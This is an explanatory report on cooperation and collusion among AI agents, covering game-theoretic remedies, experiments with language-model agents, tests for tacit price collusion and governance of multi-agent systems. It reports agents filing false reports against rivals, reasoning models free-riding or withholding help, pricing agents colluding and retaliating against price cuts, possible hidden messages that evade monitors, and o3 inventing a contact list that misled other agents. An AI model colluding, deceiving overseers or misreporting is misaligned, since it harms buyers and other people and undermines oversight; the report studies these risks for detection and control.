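The gain from defecting is what an agent would earn by defecting minus what it would earn by cooperating, if the others behaved the same either way. In the capacity game, grabbing gains an agent 5 − 3 = 2 if the other restrains itself, and 1 − 0 = 1 if the other grabs. A remedy meant to work whatever the other agent does has to outweigh the larger gain, 2.

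An assessor testing real agents can hold the other players' behaviour constant by using scripted partners. Huynh and colleagues did this in their shared-risk game, in which six players with 40 units each must together put 120 units into a pool or risk losing their savings. For each script, they found the best response by checking every possible sequence of ten moves. The difference between what the best response would earn and what the agent earned is what a principal could gain by replacing the agent.

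The gain can also be negative. Suppose the other five players each contribute an equal share of 20 units. A player that does the same keeps 20 units for certain. If it contributes nothing, the pool falls short, and it keeps its 40 units only if the catastrophe does not happen. With a probability p of catastrophe, its gain from defecting is:

40 × (1 − p) − 20

This is 16 units when p is 0.1, zero when p is 0.5 and −16 when p is 0.9. When the risk is high, no player gains by withholding its share if the others contribute theirs. But nobody contributing is also an equilibrium, because one player cannot reach the target alone. Players therefore need a reason to expect the others to contribute, so binding pledges may help more than fines.

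Changing the stakes may have little direct effect on some agents. When scripted partners always contributed the same amount, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in the contributions of four of the five models, and the risk explained at most 5%. The risk would have explained half of the variation for a player that always made the best response. Human groups in the original version of the experiment reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. Incentives still matter when agents are unresponsive, because principals can respond by replacing those agents.

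Assessors should not measure the gain by comparing an agent with its neighbours. In the shared-risk game, an agent that contributes less than the rest of its group earns more than they do, even if the whole group would be better off contributing. Huynh and colleagues simulated a population in which agents copy higher-earning models. With six agents, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to its group. At 90% risk, the selected groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. At moderate and high risk, with 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which pays its exact share. The winners changed when selection was weak or a model was removed, but a ranking within one small group will still tend to reward defection.

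### Repeated meetings

Agents that expect to meet again can threaten to retaliate. Suppose each agent in the capacity game restrains itself until the other grabs, and from then on always grabs. After every round, the probability that they meet again is δ. If both keep restraining themselves, each expects a total of:

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

An agent that grabs now gets 5 once and then 1 in each later round, for an expected total of:

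5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Restraint is at least as good if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so the condition is:

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

Restraint is worth more than grabbing when the agents have an 80% chance of meeting again (15 versus 9), but less when the chance is 40% (5 versus about 5.7). The threat of retaliation is credible because, once both agents grab, neither gains by stopping alone.

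Slow detection raises the threshold. If an agent can grab for k rounds before the other notices, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5, so with a five-round delay, the chance of meeting again must be at least 87%. Permanent retaliation also means that a single mistake ends cooperation for good. If each agent grabs by accident in 1% of rounds, about half of all pairs will have stopped cooperating within 35 rounds.

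Even when the threat is strong enough, cooperation is only one of many possible outcomes. By the folk theorem, if players are sufficiently likely to meet again, an equilibrium can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than it could guarantee itself alone. In the capacity game, an agent can guarantee itself 1 by always grabbing. Mutual restraint gives each agent 3, so an equilibrium can sustain it. But an equilibrium can also sustain a less equal outcome. If B always restrains itself while A grabs in every second round, A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. With a 90% chance of meeting again, B does better by accepting this than by setting off permanent grabbing. Both agents grabbing in every round also remains an equilibrium.

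Experiments therefore have to establish which outcome the agents reach. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that three recent reasoning models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, reciprocate. They cooperated about 91% of the time with generous partners and about 18% with extortionate ones. But a longer record of past play can weaken cooperation. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B without explicit reasoning cooperated in 99% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when given one past round, but in only 25% when given 80. Three other models cooperated almost all the time regardless of the record's length, so an assessor should test the memory setting that the deployed agent will use.

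### Fines and false alarms

A fine can make restraint the best choice even if the agents meet only once. Suppose a monitor catches a grab with probability d and imposes a fine F. When the other agent restrains itself, grabbing now earns 5 − dF on average and restraint earns 3. Restraint is at least as good if:

d × F ≥ 2

If the monitor catches 25% of grabs, the fine must be at least 8. The same fine also works when the other agent grabs, because grabbing then gains an agent only 1.

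Real monitors also punish innocent agents. If an agent that restrains itself is fined with probability e, its average payoff falls to 3 − eF, and the condition becomes:

(d − e) × F ≥ 2

With 25% detection and 5% false alarms, the fine needed to deter grabbing rises from 8 to 10. With 15% false alarms it rises to 20, and two agents that always restrain themselves then lose 3 each, on average, to wrongful fines. That leaves them with nothing, whereas they would have got 1 each by grabbing with no fines. Unless the money goes back to the agents, the smallest fine that deters grabbing leaves them better off only if the false-alarm rate is less than half the detection rate. If false alarms are as common as detection, no fine can deter grabbing.

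Exclusion from a service can act as a very large fine. If an agent earns 3 per round and has a 90% chance of continuing to the next, its future access is worth 27. A 7.4% chance of exclusion is then enough to deter a grab, as long as there are no false alarms.

Agents can also lie when a monitor relies on them to report one another. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulated marketing agents, competing chatbots and fishing companies. Half the agents in each population ran on models trained on bad advice and insecure code, or prompted to win aggressively. At first, any report removed its target. The agents with this training filed many false reports against rival marketers and chatbots, although nothing in their training concerned reporting. In these two settings, reports removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones, so d − e was close to zero. The same models reported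 mostly accurately in the fishing game, where removing an agent that overfishes leaves more fish for the reporter.

Ye and Steinhardt then gave each agent a reliability score, which determined how much its reports counted, and had a small language model check reports before anyone was removed. The score starts at 2/3. After v valid and f false reports, the simplest version is:

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f)

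An agent can offset false reports with honest ones, and after five of each it still scores 0.54. An improved version of the score replaces f, the number of false reports, with a penalty that grows with each one. If the first counts as 3, the second as 6 and so on, the same agent scores 0.13. This version ranked first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. Removing every agent that filed a false report did better in several cases, but once did worse than chance because it also removed honest agents that had made mistakes. The tests did not include agents that try to fool the checking model.

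Punishment can also create a second social dilemma, because the punisher bears the cost while the whole group benefits. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents played a game of 15 rounds. Each round, they chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not, and each could contribute up to 20 tokens to a project. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among its members. If all seven join the same group, an agent gains about 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing instead of 20. A punishment costs the punisher one token and the target three, so it takes six punishments to cancel that gain.

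The agents rewarded one another more often than they punished. Human players in an earlier version gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, whereas no model gave more than 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens and hardly punished. The threat of punishment probably did little to sustain that cooperation, so the cooperation might not last if a player persistently free-rides.

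### Reputation

Repetition does not help if agents keep changing partners, unless new partners know what an agent did before. Suppose a share s of future partners see the record of a grab and respond by grabbing, while the rest restrain themselves. The condition for restraint is then:

δ × s ≥ 0.5

Here δ is the chance that an agent plays another round with anyone. If δ is 80%, at least 62.5% of partners must check the agent's record and act on it to sustain cooperation. If an agent returns under a new name, partners cannot link it to its record.

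A record that shows only who grabbed is not enough, because an agent punishes a grabber by grabbing, which makes it look like a cheat to its next partner. One possible remedy is to also show whom each past partner had dealt with and how that partner had behaved. In tests by Tewolde and colleagues, agents cooperated slightly less when they had this extra information. They even cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, which gives an agent little reason to build a good record.

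Agents can also respond to signals that are easier to fake than reputation. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* found that, in the last round of its games, Gemini 3 always cooperated with partners of good reputation. It cooperated with partners of bad reputation more often when they displayed cooperative emotion. An exploitative agent could fake such a display without giving up any payoff.

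### Contracts, mediators and readable code

A binding contract can change the payoffs directly. Suppose each agent in the capacity game agrees to pay the other 2.5 if it grabs. Restraint then becomes the dominant strategy. If B restrains itself, A gets 3 by restraining itself and 2.5 by grabbing. If B grabs, A gets 2.5 by restraining itself and 1 by grabbing, since the two payments then cancel out.

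A contract fails if nobody can verify a breach or collect the payment, or if one side refuses to sign. It can also divide the gains unequally. When Tewolde and colleagues let agents write and vote on contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of the gain from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned only 56%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". A principal should therefore check both whether the group cooperates and what its own agent has agreed to pay.

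A mediator acts for any agent that hands over its decision. In the capacity game, it could announce that it will hold back for both agents if both delegate, and grab for an agent that delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating and at most 1 by acting for itself. If B does not delegate, A can do no better than grab, which the mediator would do for it. Delegating is therefore never worse than acting alone, and the arrangement needs no fines or payments. However, both agents must trust the mediator, and it must control their access, because otherwise an agent could delegate and still send requests through a second account. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also often declined to delegate, despite the advantage.

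Agents that can read each other's code can make promises without a third party. A program might restrain itself if the other program is identical to it, and grab otherwise. Two copies get 3 each, while any other program gets at most 1 against it, so neither principal gains by switching. This works even in a single round, but it is fragile, because one extra space makes two equivalent programs look different. A program that predicts its opponent by running it avoids this problem, but two such programs may run each other forever. Language-model agents are harder to predict from their code, because their behaviour also depends on the model, the prompt and chance. The other side needs proof that the code it read is the code that is running. Readable code does not guarantee cooperation, since in the program-writing games of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, a deceptive population could be as stable as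 a cooperative one.

### How well the mechanisms work in tests

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, reputation with the fuller record, mediators and contracts can all support full cooperation in equilibrium. In their experiments with six models and four social dilemmas, the mechanisms performed very differently. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. "Selection" means that models with higher payoffs became more common, following the replicator equation.

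| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The second column is encouraging, because selection made cooperation worse without a mechanism and better with one. But it covers competition among only six general-purpose models, none of them built to exploit the mechanism. An agent built to do so could do well where GPT-4o did badly.

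*GT-HarmBench*, first released in February 2026, tests more realistic situations. Its 1,535 scenarios come from a public catalogue of AI risks and include arms races, election manipulation and medical malpractice. Each is structured as one of six simple games. Across 15 models, mostly playing against copies of themselves, agents made the choice with the highest total payoff 61% of the time. The rate was 47% in prisoner's dilemmas, where it ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

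The way the games were presented also affected the agents' choices. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the rate of socially best choices by 10.6 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a game where the worst outcome comes when neither side gives way. In games where agents only had to pick the same option, shuffling the order of the options lowered the success rate by 10.5 points.

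The researchers then tested five mechanisms on six models, from a starting rate of 62%. A mediator that privately recommended an action to each side raised the rate by 31 points, while contracts raised it by only 3. Messages, side payments and contracts with penalties fell between these two. The mechanisms existed only as text added to the prompt, so the gains measure how models respond to descriptions of them. A real mediator or contract could have a different effect.

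Two of the mechanisms made mutual crashes more common in Chicken, where the rate rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. Chicken has the same structure as the version of the capacity game in which the service crashes if both agents grab, so an agent that expects the other to hold back does best by grabbing. When models read that the other side would give way, they often pressed ahead, and so did the other side. A promise helps in Chicken only if it settles which side gives way or binds both sides.

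### Managing a shared resource

In many shared services, overuse now also leaves less for later. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, which became a standard test of this problem. In its best-known scenario, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining stock doubles, up to that limit, so each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses.

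If one agent defects by taking 20 tons instead of 10, the lake recovers to only 80 tons. To restore it, the group must cut the next month's catch from 50 tons to 30. If all five share the cut equally, the defector still gains 6 tons overall, while each of the others loses 4.

Most of the 15 models tested in 2024 failed this test. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53% of runs across the fishery and two similar scenarios. Its rate fell to 33% when a selfish newcomer joined an established group. Letting agents talk reduced overuse by 21%.

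The problem persists in newer models. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight of them on a harder version of the game, in which each agent also needs 7 tons a month to survive. When the lake could easily feed everyone, no agent starved in 52.5% of runs. That rate rose to 75% when agents could write laws as short programs and vote on them, although the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the lake could not feed all five agents, laws barely helped.

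The agents often proposed laws that removed a member, then voted them down. Rehm took one such law and varied only the timing of the removal. Voters approved it 8% of the time when the preview named the agent that would be removed immediately, and 55% when the removal was deferred. An assessor who lets agents make their own rules should therefore test how the system presents a vote, as well as which rules the agents propose.

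Elections can help agents cooperate by selecting leaders that aim to maximise the group's reward. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), agents mostly elected such leaders, and groups with elected leaders managed a shared resource better than groups with appointed leaders or none.

### Whether reasoning makes agents free-ride

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length contributed less to the shared project than ordinary ones. The four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4, and gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions. Its written reasoning often described free-riding as the way to maximise its payoff. The other reasoning models contributed between 9.2 and 12.6. Two of them had only one run each, and the pattern was not uniform,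 since o3-mini at its medium setting never free-rode.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 withheld help in a task where sharing would not have reduced its own payoff. Its reasoning used words such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times. Payoffs don't explain this behaviour, and a fine calculated from them might not prevent it, because the agent gained nothing by withholding help.

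Later results weaken the claim that reasoning itself is the cause. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defected in one-off dilemmas whether or not they reasoned first. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, repeated GovSim and found that models trained to reason did better than general models of similar size. In Rehm's version with too few fish, turning on extended reasoning raised the survival rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, though every group that survived did so by removing members.

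Differences between the games may explain part of the disagreement. In the project game, an agent gains by free-riding unless others punish it, whereas an agent that thinks ahead in GovSim can see that overfishing will ruin its own future catch. Training also matters, since a model's developer was the strongest predictor of how much it cooperated in Affonso's comparison of 25 models. What a model reasons about may matter more than how long it reasons. In *GT-HarmBench*, reasoning about total welfare was 21 percentage points more common in good outcomes than in bad ones, and reasoning about maximising one's own payoff was 27 points less common. An assessor should test the deployed agent at each reasoning setting its principal can select, since the principal may change that setting to save money without expecting cooperation to change.

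## Detecting collusion

The threat of retaliation that stops two agents from overloading a shared service can also stop two sellers from undercutting each other. The sellers' cooperation is a failure called collusion, in which cooperation benefits the agents' principals at the expense of people outside the group, such as buyers.

Sellers collude explicitly when they agree on prices or divide up the customers. In tacit collusion, they hold prices up or output down without any agreement, because each expects the others to retaliate if it undercuts them. Prices can also be high without any agreement or threat. For example, two copies of one model may both overestimate what buyers will pay. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) cites a finding that sharing an AI model can lead sellers to high prices.

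Researchers disagree about which of these cases to call collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) uses the term for any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without human design. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) also requires evidence that sellers would punish one that cut its price. Neither definition requires intent. The broad definition captures the harm to buyers, who overpay whether or not sellers would punish a price cut. The narrow one is more useful for choosing a remedy because it excludes sellers that overprice only because they have misread the market, a mistake that a fine may do little to correct.

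### A market with two sellers

Suppose two sellers offer the same product and have no costs. Each decides how much to produce, and the market sets the price:

price = 12 − total output

| | Output of each seller | Price | Profit of each seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| Joint monopoly | 3 and 3 | 6 | 18 and 18 |
| One seller deviates from the monopoly | 4.5 and 3 | 4.5 | 20.25 and 13.5 |

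Competition is the Nash equilibrium, because neither seller can earn more than 16 by changing its output alone. If both cut their output to 3, each earns 2 more, a combined gain of 4. Buyers lose 14, because the difference between what the product is worth to them and what they pay for it falls from 32 to 18.

When one seller produces 3, the other does best by producing 4.5, which earns it 20.25. Suppose this ends the cooperation for good and both sellers then earn 16 in every later round. By the same calculation as in the capacity game, collusion can last if the chance δ of another round is high enough:

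δ ≥ (20.25 − 18)/(20.25 − 16) = 9/17 ≈ 0.53

The collusion index is the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers capture:

collusion index = (actual profit − 16) ÷ (18 − 16)

A profit of 17 each therefore scores 0.5, but two different outcomes give this profit. The sellers may produce about 3.71 each at a price of 4.59, or restrict output too far, to 2.29 each at a price of 7.41, which is much worse for buyers. Some studies calculate the index from prices instead, which would give 0.29 and 1.71 for these two cases. An assessor should therefore check which version a study uses.

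### Language-model sellers

Much of the concern about self-taught collusion goes back to a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and co-authors. Their simulated sellers used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish price cuts, with the punishment fading over several rounds. Firms seemed unlikely to use such programs, because they need long and costly training and competitors can exploit them.

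Language models need no such training, so Fish and colleagues put GPT-4 in almost the same market. Two agents set prices over 300 rounds. They could see the last 100 rounds of prices, their own sales and profits, and notes they had written to themselves. They could not message each other, and nobody told them how demand worked or asked them to collude. Each unit cost 1 to produce, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92.

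The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit. One added that the agent should not take actions that "undermine profitability", and the other added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Average prices were above the competitive level with both prompts. The undercutting prompt gave an average price of about 1.69. The profitability prompt gave higher average prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits close to the monopoly level. When asked, agents with either prompt said that lower prices sell more, so the price difference did not come from a difference in what they knew.

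Fish and colleagues then tested whether plans to avoid a price war kept prices up. They reset finished runs to an early round, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 such tests, prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 4% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. Both tests erased the notes, so erasing them cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions. This is good evidence that such plans affect prices, but the effect is small, and an agent's plan to avoid a price war does not show that its rival would start one.

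### Replications and conflicting results

Later experiments show that language-model sellers can reach high prices, but the results differ on how often they do. Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 in February 2026 and found an average profit of 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, for a collusion index of 0.43. Tran and Yu ran GPT-5.2 in the same market for fewer rounds. Only two of eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. The two results may not conflict, because Tran and Yu ran so few sessions and some were still changing when they ended.

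*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the GPT-4 experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and reproduced only some of its results. The profitability prompt again led to higher prices, but they exceeded the monopoly price in just 5% of its runs. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the competitive level.

Most of these experiments pair identical agents, which may make collusion easier. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" agents to maximise it over a short one.

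| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to data | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

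Differences in patience, data or type of algorithm weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices. Adding sellers weakened it only once there were at least four, and even five may not be enough in other markets. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five GPT-4 agents chose how much to produce, as in the worked example. The four largest, with 95% of the market, held their output below the competitive level in all three experiments.

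Collusion also depends on what the agents can see. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which the cheaper seller gets all the customers, so competition should push the price down close to cost. Agents that saw the full record of their rival's prices kept prices high. Agents that received only summaries of their own results, and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds, moved towards the competitive price. In another market, where the researchers changed one feature at a time, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices most. Each version had only five runs and the results varied widely, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

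Evidence from real markets mostly concerns older software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarises a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. It also cites repricing patterns on Amazon that are consistent with tacit collusion. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) cites work linking shared rental-pricing software to higher rents in the United States. The petrol study provides the strongest evidence of collusion, because software that only helped stations set better prices should also have helped a station that adopted it alone. None of these studies could test the response to a forced price cut by one seller.

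### Why high prices alone prove nothing

High prices can result from incompetence. Before training, the small model Qwen3-0.6B set prices so far above the monopoly level in Tran and Yu's market that it earned only 13% of the competitive profit. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) describes another cause, in which sellers estimate demand with a faulty model and then set the price it predicts will be most profitable.

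Even high profits do not prove that agents are colluding. Tran and Yu trained copies of Qwen3-0.6B against scripted rivals. Some faced a rival that copied their last price, and others faced one that often undercut them. They then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. Both kinds of pair charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. When they forced one seller to cut its price by 10%, the agent trained against the copying rival ignored the cut, so cutting was profitable. The agent trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut in full, so cutting was unprofitable. Only the second kind of pair was enforcing a high price, and the prices before the cut could not have revealed this. The result was also fragile, appearing in just four of nine training runs.

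Low prices do not prove that sellers are competing independently. GPT-5.2 matched price cuts in full even though most of its sessions never reached cartel-like prices, so it might sustain collusion if prices rose for some other reason.

### A procedure for detecting collusion

The assessor first needs a competitive baseline. In a simple market, this is the Nash equilibrium. In a more complicated one, the assessor can run the same agents with instructions to consider only the current round, since they then have no reason to fear retaliation. The assessor should also test each agent as the only seller. If an agent cannot find a profitable price without competition, its high prices in a group are weak evidence of collusion. GPT-4 was the only one of five models to pass this test when Fish and colleagues chose a model for their experiment.

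The most important test is a forced deviation. The assessor saves the market at some point and makes a copy with the same agents, memories and random seeds. In the copy, one seller cuts its price for a single round, and the assessor compares what happens next in the two versions. Tacit collusion requires both of these results:

- The other seller reacts more strongly than it would if it only wanted to maximise its current profit.
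- The seller that cut its price ends up with less profit than in the unchanged version.

Lowering a price in response to a rival's cut is not enough to show punishment, because a seller with no interest in punishing may do the same. In the market that Tran and Yu used, such a seller would lower its price by roughly 30% to 45% of the rival's cut. When the rival cut its price by 10%, GPT-5.2 lowered its own by about 101% of that amount, compared with an expected 37%. Fish and colleagues had inferred punishment from the way prices moved together, but Tran and Yu found the same pattern in agents told to consider only the current round.

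In the worked market, suppose each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, and the assessor makes one seller produce 4.5 instead of 3 for one round. If the other seller does not react, the deviating seller gains 2.25. If both sellers instead produce 4 from then on, the deviating seller earns 2 less in every later round, an average total of 18, so the deviation is unprofitable.

The assessor should try price cuts of several sizes and lengths. In the pairs that Tran and Yu trained against an undercutting rival, cuts of up to 5% were profitable even though the other seller matched them, while cuts of 20% lost money. A test with a one-round cut could also miss a seller that retaliates only after several rounds.

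Changing the pairings helps to distinguish the effects of retaliation from those of similarity between copies. The assessor can replace one seller with a fresh copy with no memory of the market, or with a different model. If prices stay high after a change of model, shared quirks are a less likely explanation, although different models can have similar ones. In a pilot for *Sticky Collusion* (2026), sellers running on GPT-6-Luna reached collusive prices in three of five markets. Replacing them ended the collusion, but prices rose because the fresh agents started near the highest price mentioned in the prompt. To avoid misreading such a result, the assessor should also observe how two fresh agents behave together.

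An assessor can test whether prices come from the prompt by removing phrases about profitability or undercutting, and by multiplying every price and cost by ten. If the sellers are responding to incentives, rescaling should leave the collusion index unchanged. In Tran and Yu's tests of seven versions of open models, rescaling changed the index for six, which suggests that these agents were relying on the numbers in the prompt.

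What agents write is much weaker evidence of collusion. Many of the agents in Tran and Yu's experiments wrote about price wars, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated without being instructed to. GPT-4 told Fish and colleagues that it would not help sellers collude. Agents may also hide messages to one another in ordinary text, so a message log that looks harmless does not rule out an agreement.

An outside authority usually can't copy a live market, especially when the agents belong to different firms, but it could test the agents in a replica or analyse their past prices. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) proposes a test based on swap regret, the extra profit a seller would have made by consistently replacing some of its prices with better ones while its rivals' prices stayed the same. Swap regret also applies to output. In the worked market, a seller that keeps producing 3 while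 its rival produces 3 has a regret of 2.25 per round, whereas a seller at the competitive output has none.

This test does not need the seller's source code, but it needs a lot of data. Detecting half as much regret takes about four times as many rounds, and the seller must occasionally try every price. A high score could also mean that the seller is incompetent rather than colluding. The difference may not matter to an authority that only wants to protect buyers.

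### Remedies that researchers have tested

Telling agents not to collude has had little effect. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found that warning agents about monitoring generally reduced collusion only slightly. In one case, telling an agent that someone was monitoring its thoughts made collusion worse without noticeably changing its written reasoning.

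Garra compared a warning with two stronger measures, using the prompt that had produced the highest prices. One was a hidden penalty that reduced the sellers' profits when prices stayed above the competitive level. The other, tested separately, was a third seller that set random prices around the old competitive level. The index here is based on prices.

| Measure | Collusion index | Runs above the competitive price |
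|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The penalty worked even though the agents did not know the formula and showed no clear sign of having noticed it. Adding a third seller had the largest effect, but a regulator cannot easily do this in a real market. Each measure was tested in only seven runs, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

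Published rules with automatic penalties have also worked in a larger experiment. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) built on *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which agents selling two products divided the market. They tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in pairs of the same model and in mixed pairs, with 90 runs per condition.

In one condition, the prompt contained a written ban on collusion. In another, a program checked the sellers' output each round for signs of market division. Its public rules set penalties that rose from a warning to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit. Repeat offenders could be suspended, and sellers that changed their behaviour could earn relief from fines. The agents received a notice of their current status every round.

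Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44% with the written ban and 5.6% with the enforced rules. The difference between no rules and the ban was too small to be reliable, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. The enforced rules reduced collusion in all six pairings, including those of different models, which had colluded about as much as pairings of the same model.

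Publishing the rules was not enough alone, since the program had to issue at least one warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs. The study also judged success by measures of market division similar to those that triggered the penalties, so agents might have learned to avoid the signs of division while keeping prices high. Total profits fell by about 16%, but fines account for part of the drop, so it is unclear how much buyers gained. A follow-up should measure the prices buyers pay and repeat the forced-deviation test while the rules are in force.

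Changing what sellers know may require less enforcement. The results of Bichler and colleagues suggest giving agents summaries of their own sales instead of a full record of rivals' prices, and those of Keppo and colleagues support limiting data sharing between competitors. But if one firm withholds this information from its agent, other firms need not do the same, and in many markets rivals' prices are public.

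## Setting controls within one organisation, between organisations and on open networks

A control is useful only if someone has the power to apply it. A company can shut down its own pricing agent, but it cannot shut down a competitor's. Reid and colleagues therefore sort groups of agents into three tiers, according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share:

- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent.
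- Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents but follow common rules, which they negotiate or a platform sets.
- In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure and nobody governs the whole.

The tier depends on whom the agents deal with, not on how capable they are. A company can change tier without noticing. For example, if a customer sends a personal agent to a help desk meant for people, the company's agent is dealing with an agent the company knows nothing about.

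Four practices become harder with each tier. Attribution means finding out which agent caused an outcome and which principal it acted for. Authorisation means ensuring that agents act only with their principals' permission. Oversight means that people can follow what the agents do and step in. Evaluation means checking that the system is fit for its purpose before and after launch. The table shows what each practice mainly requires.

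| | One organisation | Several organisations with shared rules | Open network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A log of every step and a named owner for each agent | Logs that the organisations can join together | Identities that strangers can verify |
| Authorisation | A permission check before each important action | Confirmation by both sides and time to cancel | Strict limits on the organisation's own agents |
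| Oversight | Enough reviewers, with the power to stop agents | Monitoring across all participants | Messages that people can still read |
| Evaluation | Tests of the whole system | Joint tests | Tests against hostile strangers, repeated often |

### When one organisation controls every agent

Suppose a chain of cafés has a purchasing agent that orders coffee and can start sub-agents to compare offers. A stock agent tells it what the cafés need. People at the suppliers handle the orders, so every agent in the system belongs to the chain.

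The chain can start by replacing free text between its agents with structured handoffs, which are forms with fixed fields such as product, quantity, unit and delivery date. If the stock agent writes only that the cafés need more coffee next week, the purchasing agent may guess how much. With a form, a simple program can detect that the quantity is missing and send the form back. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents, including not asking for missing information.

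A form can be complete and still contain false information, so agents also need to know where the information came from. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in the AI Village and asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them that it did not exist. A label showing who had created the file, and from what evidence, might have prevented this. The agents used models from different companies, but that did not stop the error from spreading. Reid and colleagues also cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

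An agent can get around its own limits by asking another agent to act for it. The stock agent has no permission to spend money, but the purchasing agent may treat the stock agent's request as an instruction from the chain. The purchasing agent's software should therefore check that a principal has approved each purchase before it goes through.

Sub-agents need limits of their own. If the purchasing agent can spend $10,000 and starts four sub-agents that each inherit this limit, they could spend $40,000. The limit should therefore apply to their combined spending. The chain also needs to limit how many agents can run at once. If every new agent can start three more, one agent could become 364 after five rounds. When the chain stops the purchasing agent, the sub-agents should stop too, and a time limit on each can stop any that keep running.

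Attribution at this tier depends mostly on record-keeping. Each running copy of an agent needs its own identity and a named owner, because if ten agents share an account, the log cannot show which of them placed an order. Reid and colleagues point out that the technology for this already exists. Records cannot settle who is to blame when many reasonable decisions together cause a shortage, because no single step is at fault, so those running the chain should decide in advance who answers for the system as a whole.

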